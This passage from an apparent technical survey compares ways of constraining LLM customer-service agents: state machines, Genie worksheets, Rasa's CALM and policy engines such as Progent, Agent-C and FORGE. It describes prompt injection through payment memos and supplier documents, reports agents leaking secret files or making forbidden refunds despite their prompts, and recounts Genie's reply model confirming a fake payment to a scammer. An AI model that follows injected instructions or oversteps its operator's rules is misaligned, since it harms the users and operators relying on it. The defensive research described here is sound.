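| Users who leave the workflow, FlowAgent | 32.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% |

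With cooperative users, the controllers made little difference, and on SGD the plain prompt was slightly better. With difficult users, FlowAgent succeeded nearly twice as often as the plain prompt. Shi and colleagues call FlowAgent's decline in these conversations slight, which is defensible for the share of subtasks completed (down from 85% to 75% on the company workflows), but its success rate more than halved.

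They then removed the controllers one kind at a time, again with difficult users. Without the post-decision controllers, success fell by about 1.5 points on the company workflows and on STAR, and by 8 points on SGD. Removing the pre-decision controllers as well lowered it by another 12 points on the company workflows, 8 on STAR and 1 on SGD. So on the company workflows and STAR, most of the benefit came from telling the model where it was in the procedure, not from blocking it. But the success rate is a poor measure of blocking, because an agent can reach the user's goal by skipping a required check, and nobody counted how often the hard controllers prevented that.

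Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, reran FlowAgent with the much newer GPT-5.4 on 40 telecom tasks from τ²-bench. FlowAgent's pass^4 was 0.350, compared with 0.250 for an agent without controllers and 0.675 for their own system. Although they were testing a competitor, FlowAgent's modest gain is plausible because much of the telecom procedure consists of telling customers what to do on their phones, which gives controllers few tool calls to check.

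### One model with a written procedure

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025), a system built for sellers on the Indian shopping site Flipkart, stores each standard operating procedure as plain indented text rather than as a state machine. The text lists steps such as checking the seller's status and, if it is active, asking for the listing ID. One model receives the whole procedure and a log of past actions and results, then generates the name of the next action. An embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, matches that name to the closest entry in a table of known actions. Other models phrase the questions, interpret the replies and fill in the arguments of tool calls.

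Anyone who can write instructions for a new employee can write such a procedure. When a seller asks where to find the listing ID, the agent looks up the answer and then returns to its own question, without needing a special transition. In Kulkarni's test on 220 synthetic conversations with 1,221 steps, GPT-3.5 chose the correct next step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8%.

If mistakes were independent, a 97.8% success rate per step would mean a mistake in roughly one in nine conversations of five or six steps. Mistakes probably cluster, because the scoring counts everything after a missed failure as wrong. Current models would likely do better still. But the table of actions only ensures that the chosen action exists, and nothing checks that it comes at the right time. The only hard limit is a counter that ends the conversation once the agent repeats an action more than twice. *Declarative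 Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes its written instructions as a natural-language counterpart to a state machine and says "the model is free to deviate" from them.

### Why the paths multiply

Chatbots had fixed procedures long before language models. In a dialogue tree, each node sorts the user's message into one of several branches, and the branch determines the reply and the next node. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), which describes a chatbot made of such nodes, traces the idea to 1966 and cites predictability as its advantage. But the designer has to anticipate every branch. *The Formal Semantics and Implementation of a Domain-Specific Language for Mixed-Initiative Dialogs* (Rowland and Perugini, 2025) points out that a conversation in which the user chooses among three directions four times has 3⁴ = 81 possible paths.

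The number of paths can grow even when customers cooperate. Suppose an airline's agent needs the booking number, the new date and the payment method. If it asks for them in a fixed order and accepts one per message, there is one path. If customers can volunteer information, there are 13 paths: one where they send all three items in one message, 6 where they send them one at a time in any order, and 6 where they send two items in one message and the third in another (3 groupings in 2 orders).

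For q items, *Specifying and Staging Mixed-Initiative Dialogs with Program Generation and Transformation* (2011) gives the general formula

$$\sum_{p=1}^{q} p!\; S(q,p)$$

where S(q, p) is the number of ways to divide the items into p non-empty groups, one for each message, and p! is the number of orders in which those messages can arrive.

A state machine is smaller than a tree because different paths can share states. It needs one state for each possible set of items already received, so q items require 2^q states. When a message comes in, each item is already known, arrives in that message or is still missing, which gives 3^q combinations. Subtracting the 2^q combinations in which nothing new arrives leaves 3^q − 2^q transitions.

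| Items needed | Paths | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 | 65 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 | 211 |

All of these numbers still grow exponentially, and they apply only if customers never change an earlier answer. If a customer can correct answers any number of times, the number of possible paths is unlimited. The five-state airline machine has four forward transitions, and allowing a return from each state to every earlier one would add ten more. The designer also has to decide what each return invalidates. For example, a new date after the "yes" should cancel the "yes". If the customer wants to change two bookings at once, with three items to collect for each, the machine needs 8 × 8 = 64 states to track both.

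### What designers do about it

One remedy is a shorter notation. In Rowland and Perugini's language, a single expression covers all 13 ways of giving three answers, and another operator lets one task interrupt a second, which resumes later. Such a notation works best when the answers are independent, and the 2011 paper assumed they were. At the airline, however, the answers are not independent, because the booking number determines whether asking for a date is useful.

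SHERPA uses hierarchical state machines, which group states under a parent. A transition from the parent applies to every state inside it, so the designer can write "the customer asks for a human" once instead of repeating it for each state. This helps with interruptions that end the procedure, but returning to the procedure after an interruption is harder. The standard UML notation for state machines has history states, which record where to resume, and parallel regions, which could track two requests at once. Chen and colleagues left both out of SHERPA.

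Designers can also use a language model to handle the variety in what users say. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024), from the chatbot company Rasa, describes a system in which a model interprets what the user wants and deterministic code runs the business logic. Ready-made repair routines handle users who stray from the expected path. The designer draws far fewer paths, but if the model misreads a user's correction, the code will carry out the wrong request.

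Some designs go further and specify only the constraints between activities instead of drawing paths, as FlowAgent does with its preconditions. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) does this for student grant applications, using graphs whose edges express rules between activities instead of a sequence. Any order that breaks no rule is allowed. Omissions are more dangerous in this approach, because a forgotten constraint lets the agent do something it shouldn't, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a transition missing from a state machine leaves a legitimate customer stuck, and that customer will probably complain. Task worksheets, which list the information a task needs, also leave the order open.

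Kang and colleagues keep the graph but have a second language model, the verifier, follow it. Before each reply to the customer, the verifier reviews all open requests, traces each one through the graph from its last recorded position, and sends the agent an instruction for the first unmet step. Code stores the positions, so several requests can be open at once without a combined state for each pair. On the full set of telecom tasks, pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.61.

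Putting the graph in the agent's prompt did not have this effect. In all three domains, it did no better than having no graph on tasks that required a change to the data, and on retail tasks overall it lowered pass^4 from 0.575 to 0.350. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares displaying the state with enforcing it more systematically. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, and its judgements can be wrong. It is also largely advisory, because the software intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, and the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it.

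None of these remedies helps with a situation nobody foresaw. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing designs fix the states before the task begins and cannot add one in response to what the agent finds. Customer service workflows usually hand such cases to a human.

A designer can also keep the state machine small by including only the sequences that the policy requires. Kang and colleagues classified the requirements in the three τ²-bench policies and found that ordered workflows made up 54% of them in telecom, but 4.7% in airline and 3.6% in retail. Most of the airline's procedural rules are prerequisites that a gate can check when the agent proposes a booking change: the customer is identified, the booking is theirs, the cabin allows the change and they said "yes". The agent can establish the first three in whatever order they come up in the conversation.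 A graph is more useful to a telecom agent that has to test a phone, suggest a fix and test again.

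## How do task worksheets divide the work between the model and a program?

A task worksheet leaves the language model less to decide than a gate or a state machine, where the model usually still proposes steps and software restricts its choice. With a worksheet, the model turns what the customer says into entries on a form, a program decides what to do next, and the model puts that decision into words. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, Genie, in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*. They built it at Stanford and tested it on real users.

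### What a worksheet contains

The developer writes a worksheet in a spreadsheet, with one row for each field. Like a tool schema, the worksheet gives each field a name, a description in ordinary language and a type, such as text, a date or a list of allowed values. But a field can also have a predicate, which determines when it applies, and an action, which is Python code that runs as soon as the field has a value. Whole worksheets have predicates and actions too. In Genie's help desk for students, the troubleshooting worksheet opens only if the student needs troubleshooting, and the main worksheet submits a ticket once all its required fields are filled in.

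Other columns mark a field as required, as needing confirmation, or as "don't ask". Genie never asks for the value of a "don't ask" field, but stores it if the customer mentions it. Stanford's *CS 224V Assignment 2* (2025), a course exercise on building such agents, gives the example of a field that records whether the user is annoyed.

A second kind of worksheet, the knowledge worksheet, declares a database or a collection of documents that the agent may search. A field can hold another worksheet, so a search result can fill in part of a form. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a customer wants to book a romantic restaurant in New York for Valentine's Day. The request is both a search and the start of a booking, and the restaurant the customer picks becomes the value of the booking's restaurant field.

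A worksheet for the airline's flight changes, simplified for illustration, could look like this:

| Field | Type | Applies when | Action once it has a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer_id | text | always | none |
| reservation_id | text | customer_id is known | Fetch the booking, check that it belongs to the customer and fill in the cabin |
| cabin | text, from the database | never asked | If it is basic economy, say that the flights cannot be changed and close the worksheet |
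| new_flight | Flight (a knowledge worksheet) | the cabin is known | none |
| payment_id | text | always | none |
| seat_wishes | text, "don't ask" | always | none |
| confirm | confirmation of all values | the required fields are full | If the customer says no, ask what to change |

When the required fields are filled and the customer has confirmed them, the worksheet's action calls update_reservation_flights. A tool schema cannot express the rule about basic economy, but the worksheet can do so in one line because its action can use the booking record.

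Only the predicates in the table restrict the order of the conversation. A customer may give the payment method first or change the flight at the end, and the developer does not have to define a path for either case. The names and descriptions should be clear because the model uses them to decide where information belongs. Stanford advises students to call a field departure_city rather than x1.

### One turn, step by step

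Suppose the agent has identified the customer and asked for the booking number. The customer answers, "It's QX7P2M. Do you have anything from Boston to Denver on the 19th before noon?"

The model first acts as a parser, which translates ordinary language into a formal one. It receives the worksheets, the values filled in so far, the agent's last message and the customer's reply, but not the rest of the conversation. From these it writes a few lines of code:

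```python
change_flights_1.reservation_id = "QX7P2M"
answer("flights from Boston to Denver on December 19 before noon")
```

Another component, also based on a language model, translates the question from ordinary language into a query in SUQL, a version of the database language SQL that can also search free text.

A program called the runtime then executes the code and applies the agent policy, which is the same for every worksheet. The policy always works in this order:

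1. If the customer asked a question, run the search and report the result. If the search needs a parameter that is missing, ask for it.
2. For each field that has just received a value, ask the customer to confirm it if the worksheet requires that. Otherwise run the field's action.
3. Run the action of every worksheet that is now complete.
4. Ask for the first required field that is still empty.

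The output is a list of agent acts, which are formal instructions for the reply. The five kinds are report, confirm, say, propose and ask. A say act produces a particular sentence, and a propose act offers the customer another task, such as booking a hotel after a flight. Both come from actions that the developer writes.

In this case, the search finds two flights, which produces a report act. The booking number needs no confirmation, so the runtime fetches the booking and finds an economy ticket. The worksheet is incomplete and its first empty field is new_flight, so the result is an ask act.

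Finally, the model writes the reply. It receives the acts, the current values and the latest exchange, with instructions to carry out every act and add none of its own. It might write, "There are two morning flights, at 8:05 and 10:40. Which one would you like?" If the customer picks the earlier one, the parser puts that search result into new_flight. If the customer had a basic economy ticket, they would hear about the two flights and then learn that the ticket can't be changed, because the policy handles questions first.

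The runtime, not the model, controls flight changes, and it makes one only when the worksheet is complete and confirmed. The runtime reads the cabin from the database, but it relies solely on the parser's record for things only the customer knows, such as which flight they want or whether they said "yes".

### Results on scripted dialogues

Joshi and colleagues first tested Genie on StarV2, a later version of the STAR dialogues, in which a person played the assistant and followed a set procedure. The system being tested has to predict that person's next action. It is scored by F1, which is high only if the system predicts most of the right actions and few wrong ones. The test covered reporting bank fraud, giving travel directions and playing trivia, three domains in which the next step often depends on an earlier answer.

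| | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTOD, the previous best system | 65.0 | 62.9 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 48.9 | 41.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Genie | 82.1 | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 50.8 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Genie | 82.5 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 55.1 | 42.7 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Genie | 82.5 | 83.4 | 92.7 |

AnyTOD's developers trained its model on about 6,000 examples from the other domains. Genie needed no training, and its parser was given only three examples, according to Lam and Joshi's Stanford lecture *Evaluation of Task-Oriented Agents*. With Genie, the small GPT-4o-mini did as well as GPT-4 Turbo in the bank domain. This makes sense if following the procedure is the hard part, since the program does that for both models.

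Some of the gap probably comes from the prompts. The models on their own received the procedure as prose, and the bank version is vague. If the customer fails to provide the requested information, the process "either proceeds or halts" depending on how complete the answer is, but the prompt does not define how complete it must be. Genie's nine-line worksheet for the same domain has no such ambiguity. A fairer comparison would have given the models equally exact instructions.

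The answer key has errors too. In one bank dialogue, the assistant asks a confused customer for her date of birth, and she asks who she is talking to. The procedure requires the assistant to ask again, which Genie did. The human assistant in the recording had moved on to her mother's maiden name, so Genie's correct action counted as a mistake. Joshi and colleagues attribute most of Genie's errors to inconsistent annotations like this one. Lam and Joshi also object that such dialogues are too easy for language models because few people in them change their minds or interrupt.

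### The user study

To get more realistic conversations, Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people: 22 booked a restaurant using data from Yelp, 20 submitted a ticket to a copy of a university's student services portal, and 20 students enrolled in two computer science courses. Each person used either Genie with GPT-4 Turbo or a baseline that looked identical, which was GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary function calling, the same search component and all of the instructions in its prompt.

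| | Restaurant | Ticket | Course | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completed, baseline | 54.5% | 0% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Goal completed, Genie | 91.6% | 80% | 80% | 82.8% |
| Correct tool and database calls, baseline | 50.0% | 58.6% | 79.2% | 65.4% |
| Correct tool and database calls, Genie | 88.0% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct agent acts, baseline | 57.7% | 67.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% |
| Correct agent acts, Genie | 92.5% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
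| Correct parsing, Genie | 93.8% | 85.8% | 94.1% | 91.4% |

(Genie's three completion rates average 83.9%, slightly more than the reported total, but the difference is too small to matter.)

In the course domain, the baseline made the right call about four times out of five but completed only one enrolment in ten. These conversations are long, and one bad step can spoil the result. When one student asked for the maximum number of units in a language processing course, the baseline guessed five, based on what is typical, and enrolled them for that number. Genie looked up the limit for another student in the same course and found that it was four. The baseline also invented information in 7 of its 10 course conversations, and in all three domains it sometimes submitted forms too early or without asking for confirmation. Its share of correct acts fell by about 43% during a conversation, compared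 with 8% for Genie.

Each system had only about ten users per domain, so one person changes a completion rate by roughly ten points. If 8 out of 10 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. The differences for tickets and courses are still far too large to be due to chance, but the restaurant difference is a matter of four or five people and could be due to chance.

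The baseline's score of zero for tickets is suspicious. In one baseline conversation, which Joshi and colleagues print as a good example, a student asks how enrolment and leaves of absence work and gets sensible answers. The conversation counts as a failure because the student never asks for a ticket. Participants had instructions to submit one, and Genie steers them towards doing so by asking for the next empty field. That is an advantage if the operator wants tickets, but it doesn't mean the baseline was useless to everyone who used it.

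A larger problem is that the study compares the full Genie system with a model given only a prompt. A simple gate could have stopped the baseline from submitting a form without confirmation. The results don't show how much of Genie's advantage such a gate would have provided, and how much came from the compact record of the conversation or from giving the model one instruction at a time.

Joshi and colleagues also wrote two restaurant-booking programs in NeMo Guardrails, a framework in which developers script the flow of a conversation. Both worked every time when the customer just asked to book a restaurant. When the customer's opening message included the restaurant, date and time, neither program asked for the number of guests in any of its ten attempts. A developer with more experience of the framework might have done better.

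### Would newer models need the help?

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with a newer model. A current model with the baseline's prompt would probably complete far more than a fifth of these tasks, because newer models less often forget what the customer said or skip a confirmation.

The closest recent evidence is *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, which tested whether outside structure still helps but did not test worksheets. It ran five models on 97 banking tasks in three setups: a plain agent, an agent with written instruction files, and an agent with a state machine. On average, neither kind of structure improved task success, and the state machine lowered it for four of the five models. The instruction files tended to help when the agent had to find the bank's rules through an imperfect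 search, and to have no effect or do slight harm when the prompt already contained the right documents. Genie's use mostly resembled the first case, because its users asked about restaurants and courses that the system had to look up.

In the same experiment, the state machine was supposed to verify the customer's identity before any change to the data, but this depended on software recognising the phase of the conversation, and a wrong classification could bypass the check. Attaching the same condition to the tools that write to the database eliminated unauthorised changes without lowering task success. A worksheet has a similar weakness wherever a predicate depends on how the parser interprets what the customer says. The airline should therefore also check the cabin in the code that changes the flight, even if an earlier field has already checked it.

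### What went wrong in Genie's conversations

Parsing was least accurate for tickets, the domain with the most task worksheets (seven) and by far the most predicates (18). Restaurants had two of each. Joshi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the number of worksheets. The number of fields seems to matter less, because the course domain had the most fields (52) and the highest accuracy. With only three domains, it is hard to separate the effects of worksheets, predicates and fields.

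In the ticket domain, 43% of the errors involved questions, for example when the parser searched the wrong source or omitted a search. Wrong tool calls accounted for 21%, and users refusing to give required information accounted for another 21%. In 14%, the parser changed an existing worksheet when it should have started a new one. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 14 errors, so they are a rough guide at best.

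One student asked how to request a leave of absence. The parser entered "I just need to know how to do it" as the description of a problem, and the runtime submitted a ticket. When the student complained, Genie gave instructions for enrolling in classes. The program followed the worksheet, but that doesn't prevent errors when the parser fills in the wrong values.

Genie has two ways to catch such mistakes before they do damage, both of which depend on the user paying attention. It restates how it understood a question. For example, it tells a student that it searched for "highly rated" courses using a rating above 4.4, so the student can correct the threshold. It also asks for confirmation before any action with consequences.

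Keeping only a short record of the conversation can also cause errors. The runtime keeps every task worksheet but discards search results once the conversation has moved on, which stops the record from growing without limit. In one conversation, Genie listed a course called CS432. When the student asked a few messages later how it compared with another course, Genie replied that it had not listed CS432.

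A user asked Genie for a table for 87,236 people. The field accepted any whole number, so the runtime asked for confirmation and then made the booking. A predicate with a maximum party size would have prevented this. The strangest failure came next, from the model that words the replies. The user asked about the price, which Genie had no data on, then suggested $1.8 million, and the model agreed. When the user, who later admitted to scamming it, claimed to have sent the money, the model confirmed that the payment had arrived.

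No payment took place and no worksheet recorded one, but the sentence was still false, and a customer who believed it could have ended up in a dispute with the restaurant. Lam and Joshi describe Genie as the only technique based on language models that "does not hallucinate on Query results/Actions". This conversation is a counterexample. The error was possible because the runtime controls which acts the model receives but does not check whether the reply follows them.

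The extra steps add relatively little cost and delay. Genie calls a model twice per turn, once to parse and once to reply, and Joshi and colleagues put the increase in both at about 25% over the baseline. Parsing took 1.1 seconds on average and wording the reply took 4.3 seconds. The developer's work is probably the bigger burden, because Genie needs code for the tools, a connection to each database and examples for the prompts, as well as the worksheets. Lam and Joshi list writing a complete worksheet as an open research problem, and suggest using simulated conversations to find what a worksheet lacks.

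### Rasa's CALM

Rasa's chatbot system, CALM, divides the work in a similar way. As *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* explains, the model reads the conversation and writes a short list of commands. For example, it turns "I want to transfer $55 to John" into StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) and SetSlot(amount, 55), where a slot is equivalent to a field. Other commands cancel a task, request clarification, answer a question from a knowledge base, make small talk or hand the customer to a human. The model can use only these commands, and a program checks them before carrying them out.

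What happens next depends on a flow, which is a declared list of steps for one task. A simplified flow for the airline could look like this:

```yaml
change_flights:
  description: change the flights on a booking
  steps:
    - collect: reservation_id
    - action: fetch_booking
      next:
        - if: slots.cabin = "basic_economy"
          then:
            - action: utter_cannot_change
              next: END
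        - else: choose_flight
    - id: choose_flight
      collect: new_flight
    - collect: confirmation
      ask_before_filling: true
      next:
        - if: not slots.confirmation
          then: END
        - else: write
    - id: write
      action: update_reservation_flights
```

Unlike a worksheet, a flow has an order, but the program skips any question the customer has already answered, for example by naming the new flight in the first message. The confirmation is an exception, because the setting ask_before_filling makes the program always request it. If the customer asks about baggage halfway through, the program puts that task on top of a stack, finishes it and returns to the one below. Genie has no stack and looks through all open worksheets on every turn, so a customer can switch between several requests in any order.

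The two systems also treat memory and searches differently. CALM's model reads the conversation transcript, so it is less likely to forget a course it listed earlier, though long transcripts cause other problems. A question to the knowledge base interrupts CALM's flow, which then continues as before, whereas in Genie the answer can become part of the form.

Rasa tested CALM with 71 scripted conversations for a bank's assistant. CALM passed 95.8% of them, compared with 47.9% for Rasa's older method, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents. The CALM version took 1,169 lines of code and data, and the older version took 1,713. But the developers used the same 71 conversations as a guide while building both assistants, so the result measures what they could achieve with a certain effort, not how either assistant would handle new customers. More importantly, the comparison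 does not include a language model agent with tools, so it does not show whether CALM is more reliable than the kind of agent that Genie competed against.

CALM's developers argue that a malicious user cannot override the business logic through prompt injection, because the model cannot remove or modify flows that are already running. This holds for the steps of a flow, but an attacker who influences the model could still make it start the wrong flow or enter the wrong recipient for a transfer. The program would then follow the correct steps with the wrong data.

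*ADL* (2025), which presents a competing language for chatbots, notes that CALM requires clear definitions of all its components, including the bot's replies. This is laborious, but it gives CALM an advantage over Genie because, by default, the replies in a flow are templates that the developer wrote, and no template would confirm a payment that the flow never took. Templates can sound stiff, so Rasa offers an optional component in which a model rephrases them to suit the conversation. Rephrasing may slightly change their meaning, and Rasa lets the developer decide whether the smoother wording is worth that risk.

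## How does a policy engine decide whether a tool call may run?

A policy engine only checks the model's tool calls against explicit rules and lets the model choose the agent's next step, whereas with a worksheet a program chooses it. The gate for basic economy bookings is a policy engine with a single rule.

A reference monitor is a component that checks the actions of an untrusted program. Security engineers traditionally require that it check every action, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. Instructions in a prompt cannot meet these requirements, not least because nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters.

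In practice, some actions may bypass the monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a policy engine that intercepts calls in the agent framework and in common web libraries, but not code that opens its own network connection. How easily an engine can judge a call also depends on the tool. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a payment tool, whose arguments are a recipient and an amount, with a tool that runs any Python program. A rule can easily restrict the payment tool, but to judge the Python program, the engine would have to work out what the program does.

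### When no rule applies

Most engines have rules that permit calls and rules that forbid them. In FORGE, as in many older authorization systems, a prohibition always wins. For a proposed call $c$, given the recorded facts and the history of the session, the verdict is

$$
\text{verdict}(c) =
\begin{cases}
\text{refuse} & \text{if any rule forbids } c \\
\text{allow} & \text{if a rule permits } c \text{ and none forbids it} \\
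\text{default} & \text{if no rule applies}
\end{cases}
$$

When no rule covers a tool call, the policy engine applies a default. Default-deny blocks the call, so the agent may do only what the operator has listed, as in a state machine. Default-allow lets the call run, which makes a forgotten rule more dangerous than it would be under default-deny. FORGE lets the operator choose the default.

The engine may also be unable to evaluate a rule at all, perhaps because the booking system is down. An engine that then refuses the call fails closed, and one that lets it run fails open. It is easy to build an engine that fails open by accident. Companies have long written access rules for employees and ordinary programs in languages such as Amazon's Cedar. FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language from database research, in which the airline's rule could look like this (the names of the facts are invented):

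```
Deny(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"),
    r = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),
    Cabin(r, "basic_economy"),
    FlightsDiffer(a, r).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If the lookup of the booking fails, the engine has no fact about the cabin, so the rule does not apply, and under default-allow the flight change goes through. A second rule fixes this:

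```
Deny(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"),
    r = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),
    not CabinKnown(r).
```

Now the missing fact blocks the call.

### Rules on a single call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a call to a particular tool. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. One of their rules guards bank transfers:

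```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A user can keep sending money to a son named Bob without interruption, but must confirm a transfer to a new colleague named Bob. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so it allows tool calls by default.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 requests for risky code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which fits the counts if we exclude two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. In a separate test, rules stopped an agent controlling a household robot from carrying out any hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but its success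 on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The rules targeted the same kinds of risk as the benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence about risks the rules weren't written for. Evaluating a rule took one to three milliseconds.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, chose default-deny. Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and a fallback specifies what happens after a refusal, by default an error message to the agent. In slightly simplified notation, a rule could look like this:

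```
allow send_money when { recipient == "Dana" and amount <= 40 },
fallback "Only a refund of up to $40 to Dana is allowed."
```

Somebody has to know about Dana before writing this rule. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task based on the user's request, and propose changes as the agent learns more. Since the model may read an attacker's text by then, Progent checks its proposals with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the solver tests whether

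$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

for the proposed policy $P'$. If so, the change only removes permissions and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it adds at least one, and someone has to approve it. An attacker who fools the policy-writing model still can't obtain a new permission without that approval.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in a setting that approved all policy expansions automatically, to simulate a careless user. The initial policies alone reduced it to 2.5%, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. The 1.0% result depended on how well the model wrote the policies, not on the solver's guarantee. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so approving them by hand would take little work.

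Progent's conditions, like a tool schema, refer only to a call's arguments, so they cannot express the basic economy rule. Once the agent opens the booking, the policy writer could see the cabin and forbid changes to that reservation, but enforcement would again depend on a language model detecting the problem.

### Why the engine needs a history

Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week." The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A policy that permits only these two tools still lets the agent send any amount to anyone. A fixed rule on a single call can't name the right recipient in advance, because only the transaction list contains that information.

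Progent would have its policy writer read the transactions and fill in the recipient's name. But someone who sends the user a small payment can put instructions in the memo, and the policy writer would read those too. The alternative is to write the rule before the result of the earlier call is known and have it refer to that result, as in "the recipient must be a sender on the list that the tool returned". The engine then has to store what the tool returned so that it can enforce the rule.

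### Agent-C: what must come before what

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a language for rules about the sequence of tool calls. In its retail example, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer, the lookup found somebody, and that person owns the order. Agent-C can check ownership in the store's records, so it can enforce the rule even if the owner's name never appeared in the conversation.

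Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it, extending constrained decoding from the call's format to the operator's policy. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards part of it and has the model write something else. This requires the model's token probabilities. Companies with closed models do not fully provide them, so for those models Agent-C has the model generate a whole new call. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a human.

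The rule for this case requires that the payment method match the original one or that its identifier contain "gift_card". The written policy accepts a gift card only if it already belongs to the customer. As printed, the rule would also accept someone else's gift card unless the refund tool checks who owns it.

With Agent-C, the share of runs that complied with the rules on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, so perfect compliance mainly confirms that the software works. The more informative result is that task success also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Presumably some agents went on to complete the task correctly after being made to authenticate the customer first.

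### FORGE: what influenced what

Order alone cannot distinguish an email based on a public report from one based on a secret file, if the agent read both beforehand. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Datalog rules can then follow the arrows over any distance. Palumbo and colleagues use the following policy to stop leaks, shown here with shorter names:

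```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Secret(x)  :- Confidential(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- ExternalEmail(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then opens a confidential file and tries to email its contents. The document is labelled tainted and the file is labelled secret. Both labels pass along the arrows to the email, so FORGE refuses to send it, even if no one has recognised the hidden instructions.

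In five trials of a similar attack, GPT-4.1-mini sent the top-secret plans every time, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With FORGE, it never sent them. It completed all five harmless tasks in both setups.

FORGE cannot observe the model's internals, so its graph conservatively treats each message as dependent on everything in the model's context. One outside document can therefore taint everything the agent does afterwards. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, both with GPT-4o and a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. A strict policy blocked all consequential calls once the agent had read untrusted content. It reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.6%, but the share of user tasks completed without an attack fell from 83.7% to 33.2%. The second policy judged calls by whether the user had requested the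 action and where its target came from. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks, which is still a large loss for a general assistant.

Rules for customer service did not have this drawback. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog and ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each, with three models. All the agents also had the written policy in their prompts.

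| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, average success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, pass^4 | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, average success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, pass^4 | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model, out of 150, in which FORGE refused at least one call. Average success on these rose by 31 percentage points. GPT-5.2 benefited most, with its airline pass^4 rising from 34% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^4 fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance or over-blocking.

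### Sapien: the refund, step by step

Sapien, from researchers at Google, describes the permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text. A dot between two calls means "then", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean that two subtasks may overlap in any order. Adding "@tx" after a call stores its arguments and result under the name tx. Later calls can use that record in predicates, which are short Python functions.

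Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy in words. In their notation, it could look like this:

```python
list_transactions@tx . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
                                  amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def received_last_week():
    return [t for t in tx.result
            if t.incoming and days_ago(t.date) <= 7]

def is_sender(value):
    found = received_last_week()
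    return len(found) == 1 and value == found[0].sender

def is_amount(value):
    found = received_last_week()
    return len(found) == 1 and value == found[0].amount
```

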